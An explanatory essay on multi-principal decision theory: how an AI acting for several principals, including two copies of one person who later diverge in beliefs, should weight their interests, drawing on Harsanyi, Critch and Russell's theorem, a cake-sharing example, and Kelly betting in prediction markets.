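# How an AI should weigh copies of one person who start with the same beliefs and then diverge

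## What is the problem when one AI serves several copies of the same person?

An AI system can act for several people, called its principals, such as a couple sharing a household robot or a team sharing an office assistant. When their wishes conflict, the system has to give each of them some degree of priority. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that if the principals hold different beliefs when they adopt the AI's policy, an efficient policy shifts priority over time toward whoever better predicts what the AI observes. Copies of one person are a special case because they start with the same beliefs and come to disagree later.

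Nobody can copy a person yet, but philosophers have used the idea for decades. In *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit imagines an operation in which surgeons divide one brain to make two people, and asks which of them, if either, is the patient. That question can stay open here, because even if everyone accepts both people as principals, we still have to settle how the AI should weigh them.

Ana owns an AI that manages her savings. Each year it spends part of the money on her living costs and gives the rest to whatever prevents the most deaths from malaria, the cause she cares about. Then a machine copies her. The two resulting people, Ana-1 and Ana-2, have the same memories, the same probabilities for everything and the same aims, and neither has a better claim to be Ana. They move to different cities, read different newspapers and make different friends, but they still share one AI and one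 pot of savings, and both are the AI's principals. No published work appears to apply the relevant theorems to copies, so what follows about Ana is deduced from results about ordinary principals.

### What the AI has to work with

A utility function represents a principal's aims by giving each outcome a numerical score. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to illustrate how to build one. If someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. A strawberry's score is the lowest chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that this person would accept in place of a strawberry. If a 50% chance is enough, the strawberry scores 0.5. The value of any gamble is then its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, like those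 of a thermometer, which causes a problem when adding two people's scores together.

Ana's beliefs can be written as probabilities. Her giving depends partly on whether a new vaccine programme saves more lives per euro than bed nets do. At the split she thinks the chances are even, and both copies inherit that 50% along with all her other probabilities, which together form their shared prior. Ana-1 then reads about a trial in which the vaccine did well. She thinks such a trial would go well three times in four if the vaccine is better, and one time in four if it is not. Under Bayes' rule she multiplies the prior for each possibility by the probability of what she saw given that possibility, which yields 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for "better" and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for "not better". She then divides each result by their total, 0.5, so that the two sum to one. Her new probability that the vaccine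 is better, called the posterior, is 0.375 / 0.5, or 75%. Ana-2 reads about a different trial of the same kind that went badly, and the same arithmetic takes her down to 25%, so the copies now disagree although neither has made a mistake.

The principals adopt a policy, a complete rule that specifies what the AI should do after every possible history. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier and longer treatment of the same problem, defines a policy as a rule that takes everything the machine has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A policy for Ana's AI therefore covers many situations that will never arise, such as Ana-2 falling ill in March and the vaccine failing in June.

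A policy is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would give one principal more without giving another less. Leaving half the savings idle for no reason fails this test, but spending everything on Ana-1 forever may well pass, since the AI could help Ana-2 only at Ana-1's expense. The standard is therefore weak and has little to do with fairness. Each principal judges what counts as "more" by her own expectation, using her own probabilities, so the two Anas, at 75% and 25%, can judge the same policy differently even when they want exactly the same result.

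A principal's weight is the number by which the AI multiplies her expected utility when it chooses. Suppose the AI has a sum of money to spend on the copies' comfort. Each copy assigns a utility of 10 to getting all of it, 7 to getting half and 0 to getting none. If each copy has a weight of 0.5, an even split gives a weighted total of 7 and giving everything to one copy gives 5, so the AI splits the money. It would give all of it to Ana-1 only if her weight rose above 0.7.

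Keeping the weights constant fixes the rate at which the AI trades one copy's utility against the other's, but each copy's share can still change. Suppose Ana-2 falls ill, so that the whole sum is now worth 16 to her and half of it is worth 8. With the same equal weights, the AI gives her everything, because that yields a weighted total of 8, while a split yields 7.5.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why should an AI add up utilities at all? The classic argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, first published as Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its premises. Each individual ranks risky prospects in the consistent way that expected utility theory requires, and so does whoever decides for the group (in Ana's case, the AI). The decider also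 respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the decider, and if at least one person prefers the first while nobody prefers the second, the decider prefers the first. From this it follows that the decider's ranking must match a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

with a positive weight a on each person and a constant b that makes no difference to any choice.

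Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the addition from a coin toss, and their step also applies to Ana's copies. Suppose there are two plans for handing out treats, and each copy cares only about her own. Under the first plan, both copies get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. Under the second, only Ana-1 gets one on heads and only Ana-2 on tails. Each copy has a half chance of a treat under either plan, so she is indifferent between them, and by unanimity the AI must be too. The value of "both" plus the value of "neither" must therefore equal the value of "only Ana-1" plus the value of "only Ana-2". If "neither" is set at zero, the value of treating both copies is the sum of the values of treating each one alone. Anyone who minds inequality for its own sake will probably object to this, because the second plan guarantees an unequal result and the first never produces one.

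The step also assumes that everyone gives the coin the same chances. If Ana-2 thinks it nearly always lands heads, the plans no longer look alike to her. In Harsanyi's setting, the probabilities are given and everyone uses the same ones. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails once beliefs differ, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. For two people who have different utilities but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, Mongin and Pivato state that a decider can be consistent in Harsanyi's sense and respect unanimity only if the two people's probabilities are identical.

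Critch and Russell show, as a corollary of their main theorem, that an AI can use fixed weights when its principals differ only in their utilities, even if it acts many times and learns as it goes. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some weights that never change, the AI maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ at each step, given what it has seen. The weights stay fixed because both principals gave the same probability to whatever the AI has observed. Two copies who have just woken up meet this condition, though hardly any real group does.

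Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Since utility scales are arbitrary, one can double all of Ana-1's scores, halve her weight, and change no decision, so a weight means nothing until the scales are fixed. Between strangers, fixing them requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and economists have argued for decades about how to do that. The comparison is easier for copies at the split. Each would give "I get the whole sum" the same score for the same psychological reasons, so equal weights on those scales have a clear meaning. This does not prove that equal weights are right, and the comparison becomes harder as the two personalities diverge.

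### What can come apart after the split

The copies' evidence diverges first. If one copy wakes facing the window and the other facing the wall, they have seen different things from then on. The gap between 75% and 25% on the vaccine came entirely from this difference in evidence. The copies can close it by telling each other about their trials, because the good result and the bad one cancel and both copies return to 50%.

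The copies may also come to reason differently. Suppose each copy has read both reports, and Ana-2 stays at 25% because she has come to distrust the laboratory behind the good result. If she distrusts it because of something she learned, that is evidence she can share. But her distrust may instead come from a head injury or a new habit of dismissing good news. Two people who start from the same prior, have the same total evidence and follow Bayes' rule faithfully must give the same probability to any claim about the vaccine. So if the copies still disagree after sharing all their evidence, at least one has departed from the shared prior or from Bayes' rule. Critch and Russell describe each principal by her utility function and her beliefs about the world and the AI's observations. Their model includes differences in evidence and differences in reasoning in those beliefs, without distinguishing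 between them.

Finally, the copies may want different things. Ana-2 might lose interest in malaria and start working to protect seabirds without changing her beliefs about vaccines. Some of Ana's other aims diverge even if no copy changes what she cares about.

### Aims that point at their owner

Ana's wish that fewer people die of malaria is impersonal. It does not mention her, and after the split both copies want the same state of the world. Her wish for her own comfort is self-regarding. Both copies would still say "I want to be comfortable", but "I" now refers to a different person for each copy. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". If "my country" is replaced with each country's name, they no longer agree. The paper is about a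 puzzle in which a sleeper may wake more than once without remembering it, or may exist in several copies, and Armstrong finds it far from obvious that one copy would give up a chocolate so that another could have three.

Most people have aims of both sorts. Let M be the score that Ana gives to the fight against malaria, and C₁ and C₂ the scores that the copies give to their own comfort. If neither cares about the other's comfort, Ana-1's utility is M + C₁ and Ana-2's is M + C₂. With weights that sum to one, the AI maximises

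w₁(M + C₁) + w₂(M + C₂) = M + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂.

While the copies' beliefs agree, the weights matter only for the self-regarding part of what they want. At equal weights, each copy's comfort counts half as much against malaria spending as Ana's comfort did before the split. That seems right, because two principals now want the malaria money spent and only one wants any particular comfort.

If the copies had only impersonal aims, the weights would make no difference, and Mongin and Pivato note that identical utilities leave the weights in Harsanyi's formula undetermined. The weights matter again once the copies' beliefs differ. With one utility function and two sets of probabilities, the weighted sum becomes a weighted average of the probabilities, so a weight measures how much a copy's opinion counts. But averaging opinions is a poor substitute for combining evidence. If each copy had read about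 a separate successful trial, each would be 75% confident and any average would also be 75%, but someone who had read both reports would be 90% confident.

How copying affects a selfish agent's aims depends on how those aims specify whom to serve. Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* lists several ways to design such an agent. In one, the agent's utility function contains a fixed, detailed description of the agent, written when it is created. Copies of this agent would all keep serving whoever fits the description, so they would agree on whom to serve. In another, the agent starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Copies of this agent would stop caring about each other as soon as they saw different things, so a difference in evidence would itself produce a difference in aims. Dai thinks humans cannot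 start out with the fixed description, since nobody is born with one in the brain.

### Before the split or after it

Everything so far depends on when the principals adopt the policy. By "priors" Critch and Russell mean the principals' beliefs when the AI is created, including any evidence those beliefs already reflect. If Ana adopts a policy before the split, there is one principal with one set of beliefs, and the policy covers her copies' later beliefs as contingencies. If the copies adopt it on waking, there are two principals who share their beliefs and differ only in their self-regarding aims, which is Harsanyi's case, with constant weights. If they wait a year and adopt it when their credences are 75% and 25%, those are their priors, and both may expect to do worse under constant weights than under some other policy.

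Timing affects aims as well as beliefs. The discussion under Dai's essay describes an egoist who is about to be copied and knows that one copy will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, because both copies will be the egoist's future selves. After the copying, the copy who chooses is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit for itself. To the extent that Ana is selfish, she faces the same problem, which gives her a reason to instruct the AI before she is copied.

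## What did Critch and Russell prove about an AI with several principals?

If two principals already disagree when they adopt a policy, constant weights can leave both worse off by their own estimates. Critch and Russell show this with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake and decide who gets it. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The cake will be red or green, and neither of them cares which. Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of being red, Bob thinks it has a 90% chance of being green, and each knows what the other thinks.

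If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy. Bob is as sure of green as Alice is of red, so he expects 27 too. Both prefer this policy to an even split, even though one of them will end up with nothing. They have in effect made a bet, which Critch and Russell compare to two people staking $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year doesn't otherwise affect their plans, but whoever holds the money now needs to know it to pay the winner.

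A robot with constant weights cannot carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, whatever its colour, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, halving it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). Bob therefore gets everything if r is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, and they share the cake if r is in between. The robot could let the colour decide only when two options tie, which happens at exactly 1/3 and 2/3. At 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and cannot expect more than 20. At 2/3, Bob likewise cannot expect more than 20. Whatever r is, at least one of them expects less than the 27 that the bet offers.

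### Why the weights have to move

The proof that efficient policies use changing weights starts by assuming that the robot may choose at random between two complete policies before it does anything else, and then follow the chosen one throughout. If it chooses each with probability one half, every principal's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities under the two policies.

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows what Alice expects from the policy, using her own probabilities, and the vertical axis shows what Bob expects, using his. Because the robot can mix policies, it can reach every point on the line between any two reachable points. The reachable points therefore fill a convex polygon, meaning one with no dents.

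The robot has three options for a red cake and three for a green one, so there are nine policies that involve no randomness. Critch and Russell do not list them all, but the calculation is short. Five of the nine are corners on the upper-right edge of the polygon:

| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 95% |
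| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 | 82% to 95% |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 18% to 82% |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 5% to 18% |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 5% |

Always halving the cake gives the point (20, 20), which lies well inside the polygon. The policies on the upper-right edge are Pareto-optimal, because from any other point the robot could do better for one person without doing worse for the other.

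At any point on that edge, one can lay a ruler so that it touches the polygon there and the rest of the polygon lies on one side. The tilt of the ruler corresponds to a pair of weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, neither of them negative. No reachable point beats the one under the ruler on the weighted sum

w₁ × (what Alice expects) + w₂ × (what Bob expects).

Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises such a sum for some pair of weights. The last column of the table gives the rounded weights on Alice at which each policy maximises the sum.

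These weights rank whole policies before the robot has seen anything. To find out how the robot should act later, Critch and Russell replace the two principals with one imaginary decision problem. A coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂, and the robot does not see the result. The world then works as the person named by the coin believes, and the robot's score is that person's utility for the outcome. A policy's expected score is w₁ times the utility Alice expects from it plus w₂ times the utility Bob expects. This is the same weighted sum as before, so a policy that is best for the imaginary problem is also best for Alice and Bob under these weights.

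This helps because there is a standard way to act well in a single problem with a hidden fact. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each result of the coin, then takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the coin is fair and the cake turns out red. The robot multiplies 0.5 by Alice's 0.9 to get 0.45, and 0.5 by Bob's 0.1 to get 0.05, so it is now 90% confident that the coin landed on "Alice". Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the numbers are reversed and Bob gets it, so the robot carries out the bet even though nobody told it to bet.

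The coin is only a device for the proof, and nobody has to believe in it. In the earlier version of the work, Critch says that if the robot did take the coin seriously, it would treat "whose utility function is the right one?" as a question that evidence about the world could answer. Philosophers usually regard this as confusing facts with values. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked roughly this way might experience a shift in priorities as the discovery of a moral truth.

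### The formula

Let h stand for the history, meaning everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let a stand for an action it could take now. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, at least zero and summing to one, such that after every history the robot chooses an action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o | do(past actions)) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(o | do(past actions)) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

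The letter o stands for all the robot's observations so far. P₁(o | do(past actions)) is the probability of those observations under Alice's beliefs, supposing the robot took the actions it did. The "do" means that the actions are supposed, not observed, so the robot doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about the world. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is Alice's expected utility, under her beliefs, if the robot takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Bob's terms are defined the same way. The robot may also choose among actions at random, in which case the formula applies to the probabilities it gives them.

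The value of an action now depends on what the robot will do later, so the formula is a recursion that starts at the last step and works backwards. The theorem covers any fixed, finite number of steps and any number of principals. Each principal's utility function can depend on the whole history, so a principal may care about something that can't be split into daily rewards, such as a promise kept over ten years.

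The formula uses each principal's beliefs twice. The robot uses Alice's beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit her, and it sets her weight by how well those beliefs predicted what it saw. Critch answers the objection that good forecasters don't deserve more by saying that the link between prediction and weight follows from Pareto optimality and was not assumed. If the principals reject the link, they will adopt a policy that is worse than some other policy by everyone's own estimate.

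Only predictions about the robot's observations can change the weights. If Alice and Bob disagree only about something that will never affect what the robot sees, such as what happened inside a sealed room a century ago, P₁ and P₂ are equal and the weights don't change. The disagreement may still affect what each of them thinks an action is worth.

If the principals agree about everything except what they want, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history. The robot can divide the whole sum by that number without changing which action scores highest, which leaves Harsanyi's formula with its constant weights. If Alice and Bob were both 90% sure of red and started with equal weights, the robot would halve the cake whatever its colour.

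The "if" in "if and only if" can fail when a starting weight is zero. Suppose Alice is full after half a cake, so she scores a whole cake at 20, the same as half. If she has all the weight, giving her the whole cake and cutting it in half score the same, so the formula permits the robot to give her everything. That policy is not Pareto-optimal, because halving the cake would give Bob 20 and leave Alice no worse off. This cannot happen when both weights are above zero, because the formula then favors any change that helps Bob without hurting Alice. The exception also disappears under the looser definition in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), which counts a policy as Pareto-optimal unless some other policy is better for both principals.

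### What the theorem assumes

The principals choose the robot's whole policy in advance. They do not vote again partway through or take the robot back when it starts to favour someone else. Critch and Russell note that real principals usually go on living in the world where their AI acts and may keep some control over it, but they leave that case to later work.

The robot must also remember everything it has observed and done, because its weights depend on that whole history. If it forgot the colour of the cake, it could not settle the bet.

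The principals must have common knowledge of the policy, meaning that each knows what it is, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. They must also have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they adopt it. Critch and Russell call this last assumption critical. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she ought to wonder what he knows that she does not, and she may change her mind. The theorem applies once they have finished revising their beliefs in this way and still disagree.

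P₁ and P₂ always refer to the principals' beliefs when they adopted the policy. Suppose that after adopting it, but before the cake arrives, Bob finds red crumbs in the kitchen and becomes 95% sure the cake is red. In the formula his probability for red is still 10%, and if the cake is red the robot will still give it to Alice. If Bob told the robot about the crumbs, his report would become one of its observations and shift weight towards Alice, because his original beliefs made red crumbs less likely than hers did. A principal's later beliefs therefore have no direct effect on the weights, which the robot updates using only its own observations and how likely each principal's original beliefs made those observations.

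The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Every row of the table is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives Bob nothing in any circumstances. Critch points out that each side will compare the offer with the best it could do without a deal. If Bob could buy his own robot and expects 22 from it, he will turn down a starting weight that leaves him with 18. Even once the weights are chosen, they do not always determine a single policy. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, two rows of the table tie, and the robot could follow either policy or any random mixture of the two. Alice and Bob would still have to choose among these, and they would rank them in opposite orders.

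### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tracked how the weights it gave its principals changed. They used FrozenLake, a simple test environment in which a program crosses a grid to reach a goal, and added a second goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it had not aimed for.

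In one run the ice was not slippery at all. Principal 1's beliefs made each move without a slip certain, while Principal 2's gave it a probability of 0.8, so each such move shifted weight towards Principal 1. The agent first headed for goal 2, but by frame 9 it had made eight moves without slipping, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 2's beliefs gave those eight moves a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1's would have risen from 50% to about 86%.

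In another run, on slippery ice, the first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned this zero probability, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero can never recover, because every later update multiplies it. So a principal who is completely certain about anything the AI might observe risks losing all influence over the AI in a single step.

The researchers worried that the losing principal might want to back out partway through. To estimate that principal's expected reward along the way, they ran 100 simulations from each position on the two routes, using the principal's own beliefs about the ice. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, then dropped sharply when the agent turned. Principal 1 could see that the game was lost as soon as the agent slipped. Both had good reason to accept the policy at the start, but each would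 have had good reason to abandon it later in the run that went against them.

The experiment illustrates the theorem on a very small scale. One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* complained that the agent could see its exact position on the grid, whereas the theory is about agents that see only part of their situation. Another objected that the method needs to know the principals' beliefs, which people may be unwilling to reveal or unable to state precisely. A third thought the method would discourage cheating, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well.

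The cake example shows that this hope is misplaced. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob, who is 90% sure the cake is green, tells the robot he is only 50% sure. If the cake is green, Bob's weight rises to 83% and he still gets the whole cake. If it is red, Alice's weight rises only to 64%, just short of the two-thirds she needs to get the whole cake, so they share it. By his real beliefs, Bob expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27 if he reports honestly, while Alice expects only 18. Critch lists getting honest reports as an unsolved problem, and the theorem avoids it by assuming that everyone's beliefs are already common knowledge.

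Recent tests of AI agents that deal with several people have mostly been about a different question from Critch and Russell's. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), for instance, measures whether language-model agents stay loyal to the one person they represent while others push back.

### The same arithmetic in betting and markets

Researchers in gambling and finance found the same arithmetic before Critch and Russell did. If you repeatedly stake everything on bets you think are favourable, you will eventually lose everything, and if you stake a small fixed sum each time, your winnings never compound. The Kelly criterion is to stake the fraction of your wealth that maximises its expected logarithm, which makes your wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a share costs m and pays 1 if some event happens, a bettor who follows the criterion and gives the event a probability p greater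 than m stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m).

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when everyone in a market bets this way, the price settles at the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m, where p is the probability she gave the event and m is the price. This is Bayes' rule with shares of wealth in place of probabilities.

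Suppose Alice and Bob each start with half of the money and bet on the colour of the cake. The price of a share in red is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Alice stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80% of her money, on red, and Bob stakes 80% of his on green. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the money and Bob with 10%, which match the robot's updated weights.

Abram Demski's essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* gives a more intuitive picture of this, using a table with a red side and a green side. Everyone puts all their money on the table, divided between the two sides according to their own probabilities. Alice therefore puts 45% of the total on red and 5% on green, and Bob does the opposite. When the cake turns out red, the people who bet on red split the whole pot in proportion to their bets on red, so Alice gets nine-tenths of it. Each person ends up with exactly what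 the Kelly stake would have given them, even though they bet on both sides.

If Alice and Bob each staked half of the Kelly amount, Alice would finish with 70% of the money after a red cake. This more cautious betting would leave the loser with more money, but the shares would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 bettors equal wealth and assigned each a random, fixed belief about how often an event occurs. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred 10 times, most of the wealth belonged to bettors whose belief was close to two-thirds. The spread of wealth matched the posterior of a single person who had started with no idea of the frequency and watched all 15 rounds. The market adapted by moving wealth between bettors whose beliefs stayed the same, and the robot likewise adapts by moving weight between two fixed sets of original beliefs.

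They also prove a limit on how badly such a market can predict. Under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster's loss in each round is the logarithm of one over the probability she gave to what happened. The market's total loss never exceeds any trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the wealth. For two principals with equal starting weights, the limit is ln 2, about 0.69, over the robot's whole life, because the robot's blended forecast gives any sequence of observations at least half the probability that the better of the two principals gave it.

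Economists arrived at related results by asking whether markets drive out people who predict badly. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey this work. In their model, traders with different beliefs divide up a supply of goods over time, and every Pareto-optimal division maximises a weighted sum in which each trader's utility is calculated with her own probabilities. At each point in the history, the division makes the following quantity equal for all traders:

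(trader's weight) × (discount for the delay) × (probability she gave to the history so far) × (what a little more consumption is worth to her).

As in the robot's formula, each trader's fixed weight is multiplied by the probability she gave the history. If that probability is high, the last factor has to be low to compensate, which it is when she is already consuming a lot. Traders who predicted well therefore get more. When traders discount the future equally and have logarithmic utility, each one's share of consumption is exactly her starting weight updated by Bayes' rule.

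Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when traders discount the future at the same rate, those who predict inaccurately lose out to those who predict accurately and eventually leave the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this from markets to Pareto-optimal divisions in general. They showed that whether a consumer's share shrinks to nothing depends only on her beliefs and how much she discounts the future, not on her attitude to risk.

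This can be harsh. Suppose the robot gets a new cake every day and Alice and Bob never revise their views about colour. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each green one divides it by 9. If 60% of the cakes are red, Bob's weight shrinks towards zero, even though Alice's 90% is also far from the truth. If exactly half are red, the two are equally wrong, but their weights don't stay roughly equal. Once there have been three more red cakes than green, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's. A result about equally accurate traders in Blume and Easley's survey implies that, over an endless run of cakes, each of them will repeatedly come arbitrarily close to having all the weight. Principals who learned from the cakes would instead come to agree about the colours, and the ratio of their weights would level off.

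These results depend on traders being able to bet on whatever they disagree about. In one of the survey's examples, there is only one asset, and one trader overestimates its return. This optimist saves more and eventually holds nearly all of the pair's wealth, because the other trader, whose beliefs are correct, cannot bet against the mistake. The robot's principals don't have this problem, because its policy can make any action depend on anything it observes. If they barred it from using certain observations to make its choices, they would rule out some bets, and an accurate forecaster might no longer come out ahead.

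### Do the principals bet against their own interests?

Demski notes that the usual reason for a selfish person to bet by the Kelly criterion is that her utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so each doubling is worth the same to her. A principal's utility does not depend on her weight in this way. A small change in weight usually has no effect on what the AI does unless it crosses a threshold, where the AI's behavior changes sharply. If Alice were betting her weight selfishly, she would ignore bets that could not take her across a threshold and care a great deal about those that could, but the formula updates her weight by Bayes' rule in either case. Demski concludes that the principals bet for the good of the group, since betting this way keeps the policy Pareto-optimal, but finds it very strange that altruists would bet at all.

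A principal cannot spend or enjoy weight, so it is not puzzling that she keeps some after a bad prediction. Alice and Bob exchange cake in one situation for cake in another. Bob gives up his claim to a red cake, which he thinks will hardly ever matter, and gets all of a green one in return. His remaining weight after a red cake reflects how much he was willing to give up in that case.

Suppose half a cake were worth more than 20 to each of them. By their own estimates the bet is worth 27 to each, so both prefer it to an even split as long as half a cake is worth less than 27. A robot that starts with equal weights and sees a red cake values giving it all to Alice at 0.9 × 30 = 27. It values an even split at whatever half a cake is worth, so it too switches from the bet to an even split at 27.

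The theorem also covers weaker disagreements. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, with half a cake again worth 20, the bet would be worth 18 to each, so neither would want it. After a red cake, Alice's weight would rise from 50% to 60%, but the robot would still cut the cake in half. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that the robot act as if it had shifted the weights.

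Moving weights can still leave a principal worse off than constant weights with the same starting values. If Alice starts with 90% of the weight, a robot with constant weights always gives her the whole cake, and she expects 30. A robot with moving weights halves the cake when it is green, which lowers her expectation to 29 and raises Bob's from 0 to 18. Alice would not agree to that change out of self-interest. But whenever a policy is not Pareto-optimal, the principals can find another that at least one of them prefers and none likes less. Often there are several such policies, and Alice and Bob still have to bargain over which to adopt, because each divides the gain differently.

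## What happens if the AI's policy is settled before the split?

Alice and Bob have to bargain with each other, but Ana is still one person on the evening before she is copied, so she has nobody to bargain with. She can write one policy for her AI that covers whatever may happen to both copies, and each copy will remember writing it. Under that policy, neither copy's weight depends on how well she predicts. This follows from the corollary Critch and Russell prove for principals with equal beliefs, although they do not discuss copies.

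After any history, the ratio of the copies' weights is

(w₁ / w₂) × (P₁(observations) / P₂(observations)).

When Ana adopts the policy, she has only one set of probabilities, which supplies both the numerator and the denominator of the second fraction. That fraction is therefore always 1, and the ratio stays at w₁/w₂ whatever the AI observes.

If the policy is settled before the split, the copies' later opinions don't affect their weights. Suppose that after a year Ana-1 is 75% confident in the vaccine and Ana-2 is 25% confident, and the AI then sees proof that the vaccine is better. If the copies had adopted the policy after forming these opinions, with equal weights, the proof would raise Ana-1's weight from 50% to 75%. Under the policy from before the split, the AI uses Ana's original 50% confidence for both copies, so neither weight changes. Ana could foresee that her copies would disagree,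 since one might read a good trial and the other a bad one. But she didn't know which copy would be nearer the truth, so she had no reason to favor either.

The same thing happens with the cake. Suppose Ana thinks red and green equally likely and gives her copies equal weights. A policy of giving the whole cake to Ana-1 if it is red and to Ana-2 if it is green is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each copy, while an even split is worth 20 to each. Ana's AI therefore cuts the cake in half, and would still do so after a hundred cakes. Alice and Bob valued the colour-based policy at 27 only because each was 90% sure of a different colour.

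### What the AI can do with the copies' reports

The AI can still learn from the copies. Suppose the year's malaria money would save 200 lives if the AI spent it on bed nets. If the AI spent it on the vaccine, it would save 300 lives if the vaccine is better and 100 if it is not. When the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the vaccine is better, it expects both options to save 200 lives. If Ana-1 reports a good trial result, that probability rises to 75% and the vaccine would save an expected 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 100 = 250 lives, so the AI buys the vaccine. A second good result, from Ana-2, would raise the probability to 90% and the expected number of lives saved to 280. A bad result from Ana-2 would instead return the probability to 50%, and the two options would again be equally good.

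Each report is one more observation for the AI. Because both copies started with Ana's prior, the report had the same probability under each copy's prior. It can therefore change what the AI buys without changing how much weight the AI gives either copy.

Settling the policy before the split separates how much the AI relies on a person's beliefs from how much weight it gives to that person's interests. For Alice and Bob, the two change together. If Bob's beliefs predict badly, the robot relies on them less and also gives him less cake. But if Ana-2 has a head injury and starts to misremember what she reads, her AI should put less trust in her reports about trials, while her comfort counts exactly as much as before.

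Neither copy has a reason to lie about the trials, because both want the same lives saved. But a copy can gain by exaggerating its own needs, such as an illness, because even with fixed weights the AI gives more money to whichever copy would benefit more. Agreeing on the policy before the split does not solve the problem of honest reporting that Critch left open.

### How Ana would choose the weights

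If Ana cared only about malaria, she could pick any weights, because her copies would have the same aims and the policy would use a single set of beliefs. It is harder to choose weights for her own comfort. One proposal, from online discussions of decision theory, is that before a selfish agent has observed anything, it should adopt a weighted sum of its copies' selfish utilities, with each copy's weight equal to the agent's prior probability of being that copy. If Ana thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either person, the AI should maximise 0.5 × C₁ + 0.5 × C₂. This sum is the comfort she expects for herself, so maximising it is what a selfish Ana would want the night before. The copies don't need to bargain, because agents that are still identical would all make the same offer.

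Critics of the proposal reply that an agent may be unable to rewrite itself before observing anything, that it may not know it has copies, and that a human brain cannot simply take on a new utility function. Ana avoids most of these problems by writing the weights into her AI rather than her own mind. But she still has to know about the copying beforehand, because if somebody copies her in her sleep without warning, she has no chance to write the policy.

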